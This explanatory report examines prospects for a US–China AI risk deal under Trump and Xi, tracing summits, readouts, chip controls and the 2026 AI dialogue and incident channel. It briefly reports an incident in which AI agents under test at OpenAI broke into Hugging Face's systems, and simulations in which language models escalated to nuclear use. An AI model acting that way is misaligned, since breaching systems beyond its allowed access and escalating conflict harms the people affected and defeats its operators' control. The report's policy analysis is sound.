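# Prospects for a US–China deal on AI risk under Trump and Xi

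## What counts as an AI risk deal, and what is transactional leader diplomacy?

An AI risk deal is any understanding by which the United States and China try to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, from a promise to hold talks to limits that inspectors can check. The two countries are the leading AI powers, home to most of the companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their governments also compete over trade, technology and military power, and since October 2025 they have handled much of that competition through personal meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. They should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as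 trade, tech disputes linger*.

### The shared dangers

One danger is misuse by non-state actors. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly (MacCarthy and Schonander, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). A criminal group with such a model could use it to break into banks or power grids. Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Chinese models will probably soon match it, and a model from either country can do harm anywhere. The biological risk is still hypothetical. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, warns in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a non-state actor who developed a biological weapon with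 an AI model's help could bring catastrophe to both countries.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the bounds its operators set and they struggle to stop it. Chinese and American experts both know the example of the Hugging Face incident of summer 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, adds that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the incident. She concludes from this that neither country can count on dealing with such failures alone.

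Military accidents worry her as well. A false warning or an unintended cyber action by an AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and a government that distrusts its rival may have little time to find out which it was. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played out simulated nuclear crises on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000, for all-out strategic war. Claude's moves reached tactical nuclear use in 86% of its games, though it never started an all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because a random element in the simulation pushed its move higher than the one it had selected. These games are weak evidence about real crises, in which people make the decisions. But both Washington and Beijing have recognised that AI could make unintended escalation more likely, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), which draws on a long-running unofficial dialogue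 between Brookings and Tsinghua.

### Five levels of deal

From least to most demanding, a deal on these dangers can be an agreement between two governments to talk, exchange information, warn each other of incidents, make matching declarations of restraint, or accept reciprocal limits that each can check.

Trump and Xi agreed to talk in September 2026, when they set up an official AI dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talking takes officials' time and leaves both countries free to build what they like. The political downside is that each government gives its rival a platform, and McGuire thinks Beijing wants the platform mainly to press for American technology.

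Exchanging information goes further because something of value changes hands. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. One such practice is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault before release. The risk is that dangerous information might leak, because anyone with a full account of how to get such information out of a model could follow it. Singer would therefore exclude the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He would also have the companies vet what their government shares. Other countries already cooperate at this level through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has brought government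 testing bodies together since November 2024, without China.

The model for incident warnings is the Hotline Agreement of 1963, which gave Washington and Moscow a direct line nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI counterpart in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). A government that uses such a line admits a failure to its rival, perhaps while the weakness can still be exploited. It must also know that something has gone wrong, and Xiao points out that companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about frontier models. She suggests starting small, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

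A matching declaration commits each government to restraint in its own conduct. Biden and Xi made one in 2024, when both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that neither side's policy depended on the other's, and that the negotiations were about when and where to announce the declaration. A government that makes such a declaration can't change its mind without embarrassment, and it has no way to check whether the other government is keeping its promise.

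Reciprocal limits with checks are the hardest to reach. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, also signed in 1963, stopped American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on training models above a set threshold, with monitoring of chip production and use. Both parties would forgo capabilities they could have built and let foreigners inspect some of their most valuable facilities. They would need these inspections because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues, a country that complies alone may fall behind while the danger stays much the same.

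McGuire holds that an AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that although many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, physical inspections of data centres can often be used instead. Relying on inspections makes the difficulty political rather than technical, because each government would have to let the inspectors in.

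Experts also disagree about whether a deal should advance in stages toward formal limits. *An International Agreement* proposes starting with groundwork, such as tracking AI hardware and building coalitions, then increasing transparency and communication, and finally putting the limits into effect through a formal agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practice, with red lines possible only after trust has grown. The events of 1963 don't fit either plan very well. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to both the hotline and the test ban that year, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, which neither wanted to repeat.

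### Bargains between leaders

Transactional leader diplomacy is foreign policy that heads of state conduct through personal meetings, trading one concession for another. The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 show how many issues such talks can cover. According to The Straits Times, the meetings before Shenzhen had produced new bodies for trade and investment, a US$30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and an agreement to communicate better on AI risks. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers. When so many issues are under negotiation at once, a president can concede on one to gain on another, which negotiators call issue linkage.

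When officials build an agreement from the bottom up, specialists work on a single subject, settle definitions and draft a text, which the leaders approve when it is nearly done. Under Trump and Xi, the leaders agree first. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University described this sequence to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). He said the presidents had reached consensus in Beijing and Washington, and working teams should now make sure it is carried out.

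The advantage of leader diplomacy is that two presidents can start a process in an afternoon, while officials whose leaders don't want to settle can talk for years. McGuire notes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators got no substantive results before the Cuban missile crisis. But the presidents may leave the hard definitions for later, and anything they agree depends on the two of them. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge"; The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that Trump has two years left in office. Xi called diplomacy between the two heads of state irreplaceable, according to the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*.

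### Readouts and fact sheets

A meeting of leaders can end without a signed text. In that case, the public learns the results from readouts, which are each government's own account of what happened, and from fact sheets, which list the outcomes that government claims. The other government does not have to agree with either.

The two governments' accounts differ partly because each writes for its home audience. Webster explained this well before Trump took office, in *After Obama and Xi meet, their governments tell different stories*. After the first day of talks in Beijing in May 2026, the White House mentioned Chinese investment in the United States, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme. Beijing left out all three and included a stark warning over Taiwan that the White House omitted, according to Semafor's *US, China readouts tell two opposing stories*. Liu's *China and the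 U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found that Washington was advertising deals, while Beijing was advertising a doctrine.

Ambiguity can also be part of the bargain. According to Pekingnology's *Beijing Did Not Simply “Write the Script”*, the phrase "strategic stability" came out of that summit after some back-and-forth. Beijing wanted a broad formula for the whole relationship, Washington accepted a version with its own words about fairness and reciprocity, and each then described the result in the way that suited it.

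So a promise that appears in only one readout is one government's claim until the other confirms it. A topic that neither side mentions is harder to interpret. Rush Doshi noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump, Xi, and Making Presidential Phone Call* that neither side mentioned AI chip exports after an earlier Trump–Xi phone call, despite all the attention on them. The leaders may not have discussed the subject, or both may have preferred not to publish what they said.

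### Chips and export controls

Advanced AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers link thousands of them in data centres to train a model, which means adjusting its internal values using vast amounts of data, and then to run it for users. More chips allow larger training runs and more users. Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell such chips and related technology to China, or forbid the sale. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department also issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. McGuire calls computing power the most critical input into AI and estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much of it in 2026 as American firms. Chips therefore keep coming up in talks about safety. In an exchange known as "chips for safety", Washington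 would loosen the controls in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Singer reports that the idea was rejected in 2024.

### Geneva, May 2024

The two governments held one official dialogue on AI before Trump returned to office. Biden and Xi agreed to it at their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 with different agendas. An American official described an exchange of views on technical risks that wasn't aimed at particular results, according to Han's report *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

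Most accounts of what followed are American, and they agree that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all describe it this way, and McGuire takes it as proof that China sees safety talks as a way to close the gap in AI. McGuire was in government at the time, so he is well informed, but he also has a position to defend because he now argues for tighter controls.

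The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, confirms the complaint. China "expressed a stern stance" on American restrictions and asked for the United Nations to lead on global AI rules. The rest of the story is complicated by the fact that Beijing sent more than diplomats. Yang Tao, a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, led the Chinese side, but the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator also sent people. Their presence does not show how much technical expertise was in the room. The American side also had a grievance, which later American retellings leave out. It raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), which does not mention export controls.

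A separate commentary in Geopolitechs found it more revealing than the complaints that Beijing had chosen its North America department to chair the meeting, although its arms control department handles international talks on AI. Geopolitechs took this to mean that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a matter of US–China relations. It also reported that American experts wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while most Chinese experts were more concerned with their country's right to develop AI. Some Chinese experts thought China already regulated AI more strictly than the United States, where Congress had passed no AI law. In *Keeping the genie bottled*, the Tsinghua scholars Sun and Zhang (2024) put American efforts to hold back Chinese technology first among the obstacles to cooperation, and did not expect the United States to loosen its controls soon.

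The Geneva meeting ended without an agreement, and neither government had expected one. Whether it failed depends on whether it produced the nuclear statement later that year. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, says it did, but Singer sees no meaningful progress. The order of events is consistent with the newsletter's claim but doesn't prove it. No second round had taken place by May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks.

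## What did the Busan summit and Trump's "G2" signal about AI?

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, their first meeting in person since 2019. They were there mainly to stop a trade war from getting worse. China's account of the meeting devoted two words to cooperation on AI, and the American account didn't mention it.

### The terms of the truce

Both governments had threatened serious damage before the summit. On 9 October, China announced sweeping new export controls on rare earths, minerals used in smartphones, electric cars and fighter jets. Trump planned an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November. *Celebrating the Arsonist* (Froman, 2025) compares Trump's delight at the summit's result to praising an arsonist for calling the fire department.

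According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China suspended the October controls and promised to stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl to North America. It would also buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million a year for the next three years. The United States kept its steepest tariffs on hold until 10 November 2026. It also halved its fentanyl tariff to 10%, which lowered the average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, as Kurtenbach (2025) reported in *Trump boasts after ‘amazing’ meeting with Xi*.

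Washington also suspended for a year its new "affiliates rule", an export control that would have extended US restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on a US blacklist. Bessent said the suspension was "in return for" China's suspension of its rare-earth licensing regime, according to NDTV's *Mismatch In US, China Statements After Xi-Trump Summit. A Breakdown*. The two governments had therefore traded a technology restriction for minerals more than six months before they agreed to start an AI dialogue.

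Trump had expected to talk for three to four hours, but the meeting lasted 100 minutes and ended without a joint news conference, according to DW's *Trump-Xi talks buy time not trust over trade dispute* (2025). On the flight home he rated it 12 out of 10. He called the result a one-year deal and said he expected the two sides to extend it "very routinely", according to the Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2025).

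### Two words in China's readout

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi saw good potential for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration and "telecom fraud, anti-money laundering, artificial intelligence, and responding to infectious diseases". He said the "competent departments" should strengthen their dialogue, but didn't name them, set a date or mention any danger from AI. The other items on the list are all cross-border problems, so he may have had risks in mind, but the wording would also fit joint research.

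The readout also presents the list as Xi's own view. A separate passage on what the two presidents agreed mentions the economy, trade, energy and exchanges between their peoples, but not AI.

No official American account of the meeting mentioned cooperation on AI. On the plane, Trump mentioned AI only once, when he said Xi had congratulated him on the investment flowing into the United States. He also said that they had discussed chips and that China would talk to the chipmaker Nvidia about buying some, though not its top Blackwell line. The day before, he had talked of raising Blackwell with Xi. The fact sheet covers Chinese investigations of American chip companies and supplies of older chips. NDTV's item-by-item comparison of the two governments' statements has a row for chips, where the Chinese column reads "No mention", but no row for AI cooperation.

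Trump was thus publicising chip sales, while Beijing emphasised cooperation. But the lack of any mention of AI cooperation in the American account is weak evidence that Washington had rejected it, because the two accounts also differed on the main terms. China gave no figure for soybeans, and it mentioned only the October rare-earth controls, whereas the White House claimed that China would in effect remove controls dating back to 2023. Trump did mention AI cooperation after the next summit, in May 2026, telling reporters that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

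### The G2

Just before the Busan meeting, Trump posted on his social media platform, "THE G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" The American economist C. Fred Bergsten proposed a G2, or Group of Two, in 2005 because he thought the world would make no progress on economic problems unless its two largest economies talked to each other. Tang (2025) writes in *Trump’s seemingly offhand reference to a ‘G2’ hands status to China* that Bergsten didn't want it to replace wider groups such as the G20. In 2009 Zbigniew Brzezinski, formerly Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, suggested an "informal G2" that would also take on climate change, according to Kwan's *“Trump-Style G2” Will Transform the International Order and U.S.-China Relations*.

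Barack Obama's administration discussed the idea of a G2 without adopting it. Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, told Obama in 2009 that "global issues should be decided by all nations in the world", according to The Star's *‘Not enthusiastic’* (2025). But Mira Rapp-Hooper, who worked on Asia in Biden's National Security Council, told Tang that China had embraced the term. Both accounts could be partly right if Beijing liked the equal status but not the label.

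That was roughly how Beijing responded in 2025. Trump wrote after the summit that his "G2 meeting" would lead to "everlasting peace and success", and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, repeated the term. When an Indian journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries could "jointly shoulder our responsibility as major countries", then described China as a developing country that would practise "true multilateralism" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 31, 2025*, 2025). Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), said the term has a "hegemonic undertone" and would put off countries such as India and Brazil. Dominic Chiu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought China's leaders probably welcomed it in private, as a sign that Washington saw them as equals.

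Rapp-Hooper, who served under Biden, warned that America's allies would fear deals made at their expense. She doesn't speak for any ally, but analysts in Asia expressed similar fears. In Sharma's *With ‘G-2’, Trump elevates Xi as equal* (2025), Sriparna Pathak, a professor of Chinese studies in India, said that her country could not count on American support for the next four years. Kwan, who works at a Japanese research institute, expects the United States and China to tolerate each other's spheres of influence, and wants Japan and the European Union to lead a "third axis" in response.

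The G2 idea arguably suits AI better than it suits climate change, because so few countries build frontier models. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Beijing think tank, came close to endorsing the idea in May 2026. According to aisafetychina, it argued that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to move the world toward an effective framework for AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University disagreed, arguing that a few technological powers should not run AI governance as a closed club and that developing countries must take part. Beijing can hold talks with Washington without settling this disagreement, but it will probably want to present any result as a contribution to wider rules, as it did in Geneva when it asked for the United Nations to lead.

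### An opening or a courtesy?

Optimists about an AI risk deal could see Busan as an opening. Chinese scholars had named American efforts to hold back China's technology as the main obstacle to cooperation, and a president who treats China as an equal makes their suspicion of the United States a little easier to set aside. The two leaders also agreed to keep in regular contact. Days later, Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and deescalate" problems, Fox News reported. Weitz, of the Hudson Institute, thought the narrow talks on chip controls could usefully widen to cyber issues.

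The other reading is that the presidents had postponed their trade dispute and that Xi mentioned AI out of courtesy. DW listed AI among the subjects they had "largely sidestepped". The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* (2025) found that the deal mostly returned the two countries to where they were before September. It predicted that Beijing would conclude that its rare-earth threat had worked. Josef Gregory Mahoney, a professor in Shanghai, told TRT World for *Trump describes meeting with Xi as ‘G2’* that he thought the one-year terms were timed for the American elections, since they would spare Republicans some economic pain before the November 2026 midterms. An opinion article in the New York Post (2025) predicted that the peace would probably end as soon as either leader took a competitive step.

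In late 2025 the evidence favoured the second reading. The soybean and tariff terms had quantities and dates, while AI had neither, and the two governments held no official talks on AI risks in the months that followed. The military channels were also a promise, and in January 2026 the US senator Christopher Coons was still complaining that the two militaries had too few lines of communication. The best argument for an opening was that the truce gave Trump and Xi a year in which they could keep meeting.

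### Four meetings in a year

Trump said on the flight from Busan that he would go to China in April 2026 and that Xi would visit the United States later. He accepted a formal invitation to Beijing in a phone call with Xi on 24 November. The next day Bessent counted four possible meetings in 2026 and said they would give the relationship "great stability", according to The Korea Times (2025). Two would take place at summits that were already planned, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen and the G20 at Trump's resort in Doral, near Miami.

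| Meeting | Plan in November 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's state visit to Beijing | April 2026 | 13–15 May 2026 |
| Xi's state visit to the United States | Later in 2026 | September 2026, Washington |
| APEC summit, Shenzhen | November 2026, if Trump attended | The two met there in November |
| G20 summit, Doral | December 2026 | Still to come |

Trump's visit was still planned for April when the two countries' foreign ministers met in Munich in mid-February, according to Caixin Global (2026), but it slipped by about a month. Even on the eve of the trip, the China specialist Jonathan Czin doubted that all four meetings would happen, partly because Xi doesn't much like travelling, Fortune (2026) reported. By June, Xi's visit was expected in September, and Trump had indicated that he would return to China for "a big conference", according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

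A series of meetings can give officials a series of deadlines. Once a visit has a date, they need something for their leaders to announce, so they have to finish or drop proposals that might have sat in a ministry for months. At the next meeting, each leader can ask what became of the last promise. The trade truce shows how this works. It was due to expire on 10 November 2026, eight days before the APEC summit opened in Shenzhen, so the presidents had to extend it or risk meeting with the tariffs back in force. They extended it to 10 January 2027, a few weeks after the G20.

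AI had no such expiry date, so unless one of the leaders put it on the agenda, a meeting could pass without anyone having to produce anything on it. Deadlines also favour what officials can finish in time, and a promise to talk is much quicker to write than a limit that inspectors can check. Graham Allison of Harvard argued at Davos in January that leaders' meetings are not enough, and that officials one or two levels below them need to talk continuously and in private. Kwan similarly criticises the arrangement for having no permanent body behind it.

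Trump's first term also gives reason to doubt Bessent's "great stability". He and Xi met four times in seven months early in that term, in Florida, Germany, Beijing and Vietnam (Business Standard, 2025), but the two countries went on to fight a trade war.

### Calls for AI talks before the Beijing summit

In early 2026 the public calls for AI talks came mostly from scholars, former officials and a few American senators. Zhao Hai, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, spoke on the same Davos panel as Allison. He rejected the idea of a technology war and called for the two governments and societies to resume talking about how to regulate AI, according to Zhao Huanxin's *Panelists* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily. Coons, a Democrat, told the panel that AI was the most pressing security tension between the two countries.

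At the Munich Security Conference in February, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, aisafetychina reported. Her appeal is hard to attribute to the Busan summit because she had already argued in Paris a year earlier that work on AI safety should rise above geopolitics, according to CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

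The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua also predates the truce. More than 40 people took part in its fourteenth round, held in Munich that same week. They tried to agree on what "loss of control" means and discussed how non-state actors might misuse AI, according to CISS (2026). Jiang (2026), a Fudan researcher who attended other events in Munich, found European and American experts increasingly worried about such misuse. In May, Bessent named misuse by non-state actors as the target of the official talks, so the experts had at least identified a subject on which the governments could agree.

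On 30 April Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a meeting on Capitol Hill at which Chinese and American scholars warned of existential risks from AI and called for more international cooperation, according to I-AIIG (2026), a Tsinghua institute. In *China and the United States Should Manage AI Competition* (2026), Fudan's Zhao Minghao recommended gradual talks divided into separate modules. He also noted that American policy had moved away from governing AI's risks and toward speeding up innovation. Neither Coons nor Sanders belongs to Trump's party, so their support was weak evidence of what the White House would do. US officials did not tell reporters until days before Trump left for Beijing that they would raise concerns about AI there, and according to The Star they gave no specifics.

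## How did the two governments get from Busan to an official AI dialogue?

In the months after Busan, Washington and Beijing's negotiations over AI were mostly about chips and computing power. The Trump administration stayed lukewarm about reviving the safety talks Biden began, though many people had expected it to do so, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two governments' approach changed in the spring of 2026, after an American company built a model that worried officials in both capitals.

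### The effect of Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities, on 7 April, five weeks before Trump flew to Beijing. These vulnerabilities are mistakes in a program's code that let an outsider do something its makers never intended, such as reading private files or taking control of a machine. Until the makers learn of a flaw and repair it, anyone else who finds it can use it. Finding such flaws had usually taken skilled people a long time. A model that finds them quickly helps defenders as much as attackers, so a great deal depends on who gets it first, and Anthropic decided that itself by limiting the release.

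In Washington, the main worry was that such models would spread. Bessent told CNBC that Mythos was a "step function jump", or sudden leap, in ability, and that he expected similar leaps from OpenAI and Google within months. If he was right, the government would soon have to keep several such models out of the wrong hands.

Beijing took longer to take the model seriously. Its official response treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, writes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. She says this scepticism turned into concern that American companies might develop powerful cyber tools and refuse to share them while China's telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics systems remained exposed. In her view, this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on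 misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. She also expects Beijing to keep promoting AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

Lee thinks Mythos at least partly explains why AI safety gained momentum just before the summit. The evidence of its influence is stronger for Washington than for Beijing, because Bessent brought up Mythos when he described the planned talks, whereas Lee offers an analyst's reading of Chinese thinking and quotes no official. Mythos can't be the whole explanation, because experts from both countries were already discussing misuse by non-state actors in February, and the presidents' meeting was scheduled before Anthropic announced Mythos.

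The two governments also wanted different things. Washington wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and the simplest way was to let fewer people use them. Beijing worried that it would be shut out. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist who also wrote for DigiChina, suggested that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses, to help it strengthen its critical infrastructure. But a tool that finds flaws so they can be repaired can also be used for attacks, so American officials would have to trust China with the ability they were trying to contain.

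### Beijing, 13–15 May

Bessent gave the clearest American account of the talks' purpose. He told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He said talks were possible because China was substantially behind the United States but had a very advanced AI industry. He also praised American companies for cooperating voluntarily with the government and said he did not want to stifle innovation. If cooperation remained voluntary, the American side of any protocol would depend on the companies' willingness to comply.

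Trump was less sure. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he answered "That could be", then said it was hard to do while they were competing. A moment later he said he wanted some guardrails. Most of his answer was about how far ahead the United States was, and he claimed Xi had been very surprised by its progress.

The American written account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published on 17 May, does not mention AI. It lists two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, along with an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases through 2028. It also names the minerals whose shortages China promised to address. The fact sheet covers Iran's nuclear programme and North Korea as well, so the economic focus of its full title,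 which refers to results for American workers, farmers and industry, may not explain why it leaves out AI safety.

The Chinese foreign ministry officially confirmed the dialogue on 19 May. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told a reporter that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue, according to Geopolitechs. He described its purpose broadly, as promoting the development and governance of AI for the benefit of all humanity, and did not repeat Bessent's point about non-state actors. As at Busan, only Beijing had put AI cooperation into an official statement, but this time senior Americans had confirmed on television that the subject came up.

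At the summit, the two governments agreed to talk about AI but published no date, agenda or list of participants. The Board of Trade and the Board of Investment, by contrast, had names and defined tasks.

### The wait until September

Bessent had said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest. On 21 July, however, Reuters reported, citing five anonymous sources, that the two governments were planning talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Quartz, 2026). Bessent would lead the American side, but the governments had not settled the dates, place, agenda or other participants. One source said China would spend the next month deciding which ministries should send officials.

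Quartz reported that China wanted technical talks rather than political ones. By the usual American account, Washington sent technical experts to Geneva and Beijing sent diplomats, so this would be a surprising change. Mythos may be one reason for it, since a country worried about its own networks has practical questions to ask. Triolo expected the first meeting to produce little more than agreement on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier model.

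The White House and the Treasury did not respond to questions about the plan, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), and China's foreign ministry had not commented publicly since May.

Meanwhile, both governments were considering ways to restrict access to AI models. The Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had recently pressured Anthropic to disable its newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide in response to a hacking incident linked to China. The administration was also considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, according to Quartz.

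While China prepared for talks with the United States, Xi also sought partners elsewhere. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July, he presented China as the leading supporter of open-source AI and promised training programmes for developing countries. Twenty-nine countries, not including the United States, signed up to create a China-backed AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

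### New York, 20 September

The two governments held their first official AI talks of Trump's second term in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House. The talks were part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative.

Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The rest is about trade. Bessent gave reporters far more detail, saying that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security and that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He argued that the world's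 two leading AI powers should be more open with each other, as they would be about any activity that crosses borders.

He also said the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue, to be called the "US-China AI dialogue", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Greer said export controls were not on the agenda when they discussed AI. If so, China had agreed to discuss AI safety without including the chip restrictions in those talks, at least that day. Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, said a working group would continue the discussions on Monday.

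In Geneva in 2024, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. In New York, the leading figures on both sides were the officials who negotiate tariffs. They could move quickly because they were in regular contact and had an imminent summit to prepare. But the reports of the meeting name no AI specialist from either country, although the working group may have included some, so it isn't clear whether Beijing got the technical discussion it had asked for.

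The talks also took place in a hostile atmosphere. Trump's officials and American AI companies were accusing Chinese firms of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's, and Beijing threatened to retaliate if Washington took action against Chinese AI companies. Bessent had recently warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. Even so, he said he was open to discussing how to avoid shared risks.

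### Washington, 24–25 September

Before the summit, Trump wrote on social media that he and Xi would talk a great deal about super intelligence, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", as did China. Xi was more cautious. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

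Trump's claim about China was partly right. American technology leaders had called for slower AI development for safety's sake, and the Chinese foreign ministry had dismissed those calls as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reported. So neither government was asking the other to slow down, and the summit could produce agreement only on subjects that would not affect the AI race.

The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday, and Beijing published its own list the next day. The passages on AI were almost the same, which had not happened after Busan or the Beijing summit. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and "in November 2026" in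 Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The dialogue is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese text.

The most visible difference was the name. Trump had decided that "artificial intelligence" was a poor name for the technology. Five days after Bessent spoke of an "AI dialogue", the White House announced the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it, but Beijing called the body the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

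Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry neither agreed nor disagreed, saying that it "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A Reuters report carried in NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* summarised this as Beijing saying that it valued Washington's use of the term, which sounds warmer than the quoted statement. The ministry seems to have wanted to avoid contradicting Trump in public while keeping its own vocabulary. In technical use, "superintelligence" means an AI far more capable than people, so a reader who didn't know about Trump's renaming could easily think that the dialogue was about such systems, when it covers AI in general.

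They disagreed more seriously about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. On 28 September Guo called the same dialogue "an important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two governments can postpone this argument while they only exchange views. It will matter more if they want to turn a shared practice into a rule, because Beijing would probably want to take the rule to the United Nations and Washington has said it would refuse.

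CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups were important because they could stop disputes from escalating. The summit gave the AI dialogue a name and a month for its next exchange, neither of which it had in May.

### Bessent's agenda for November

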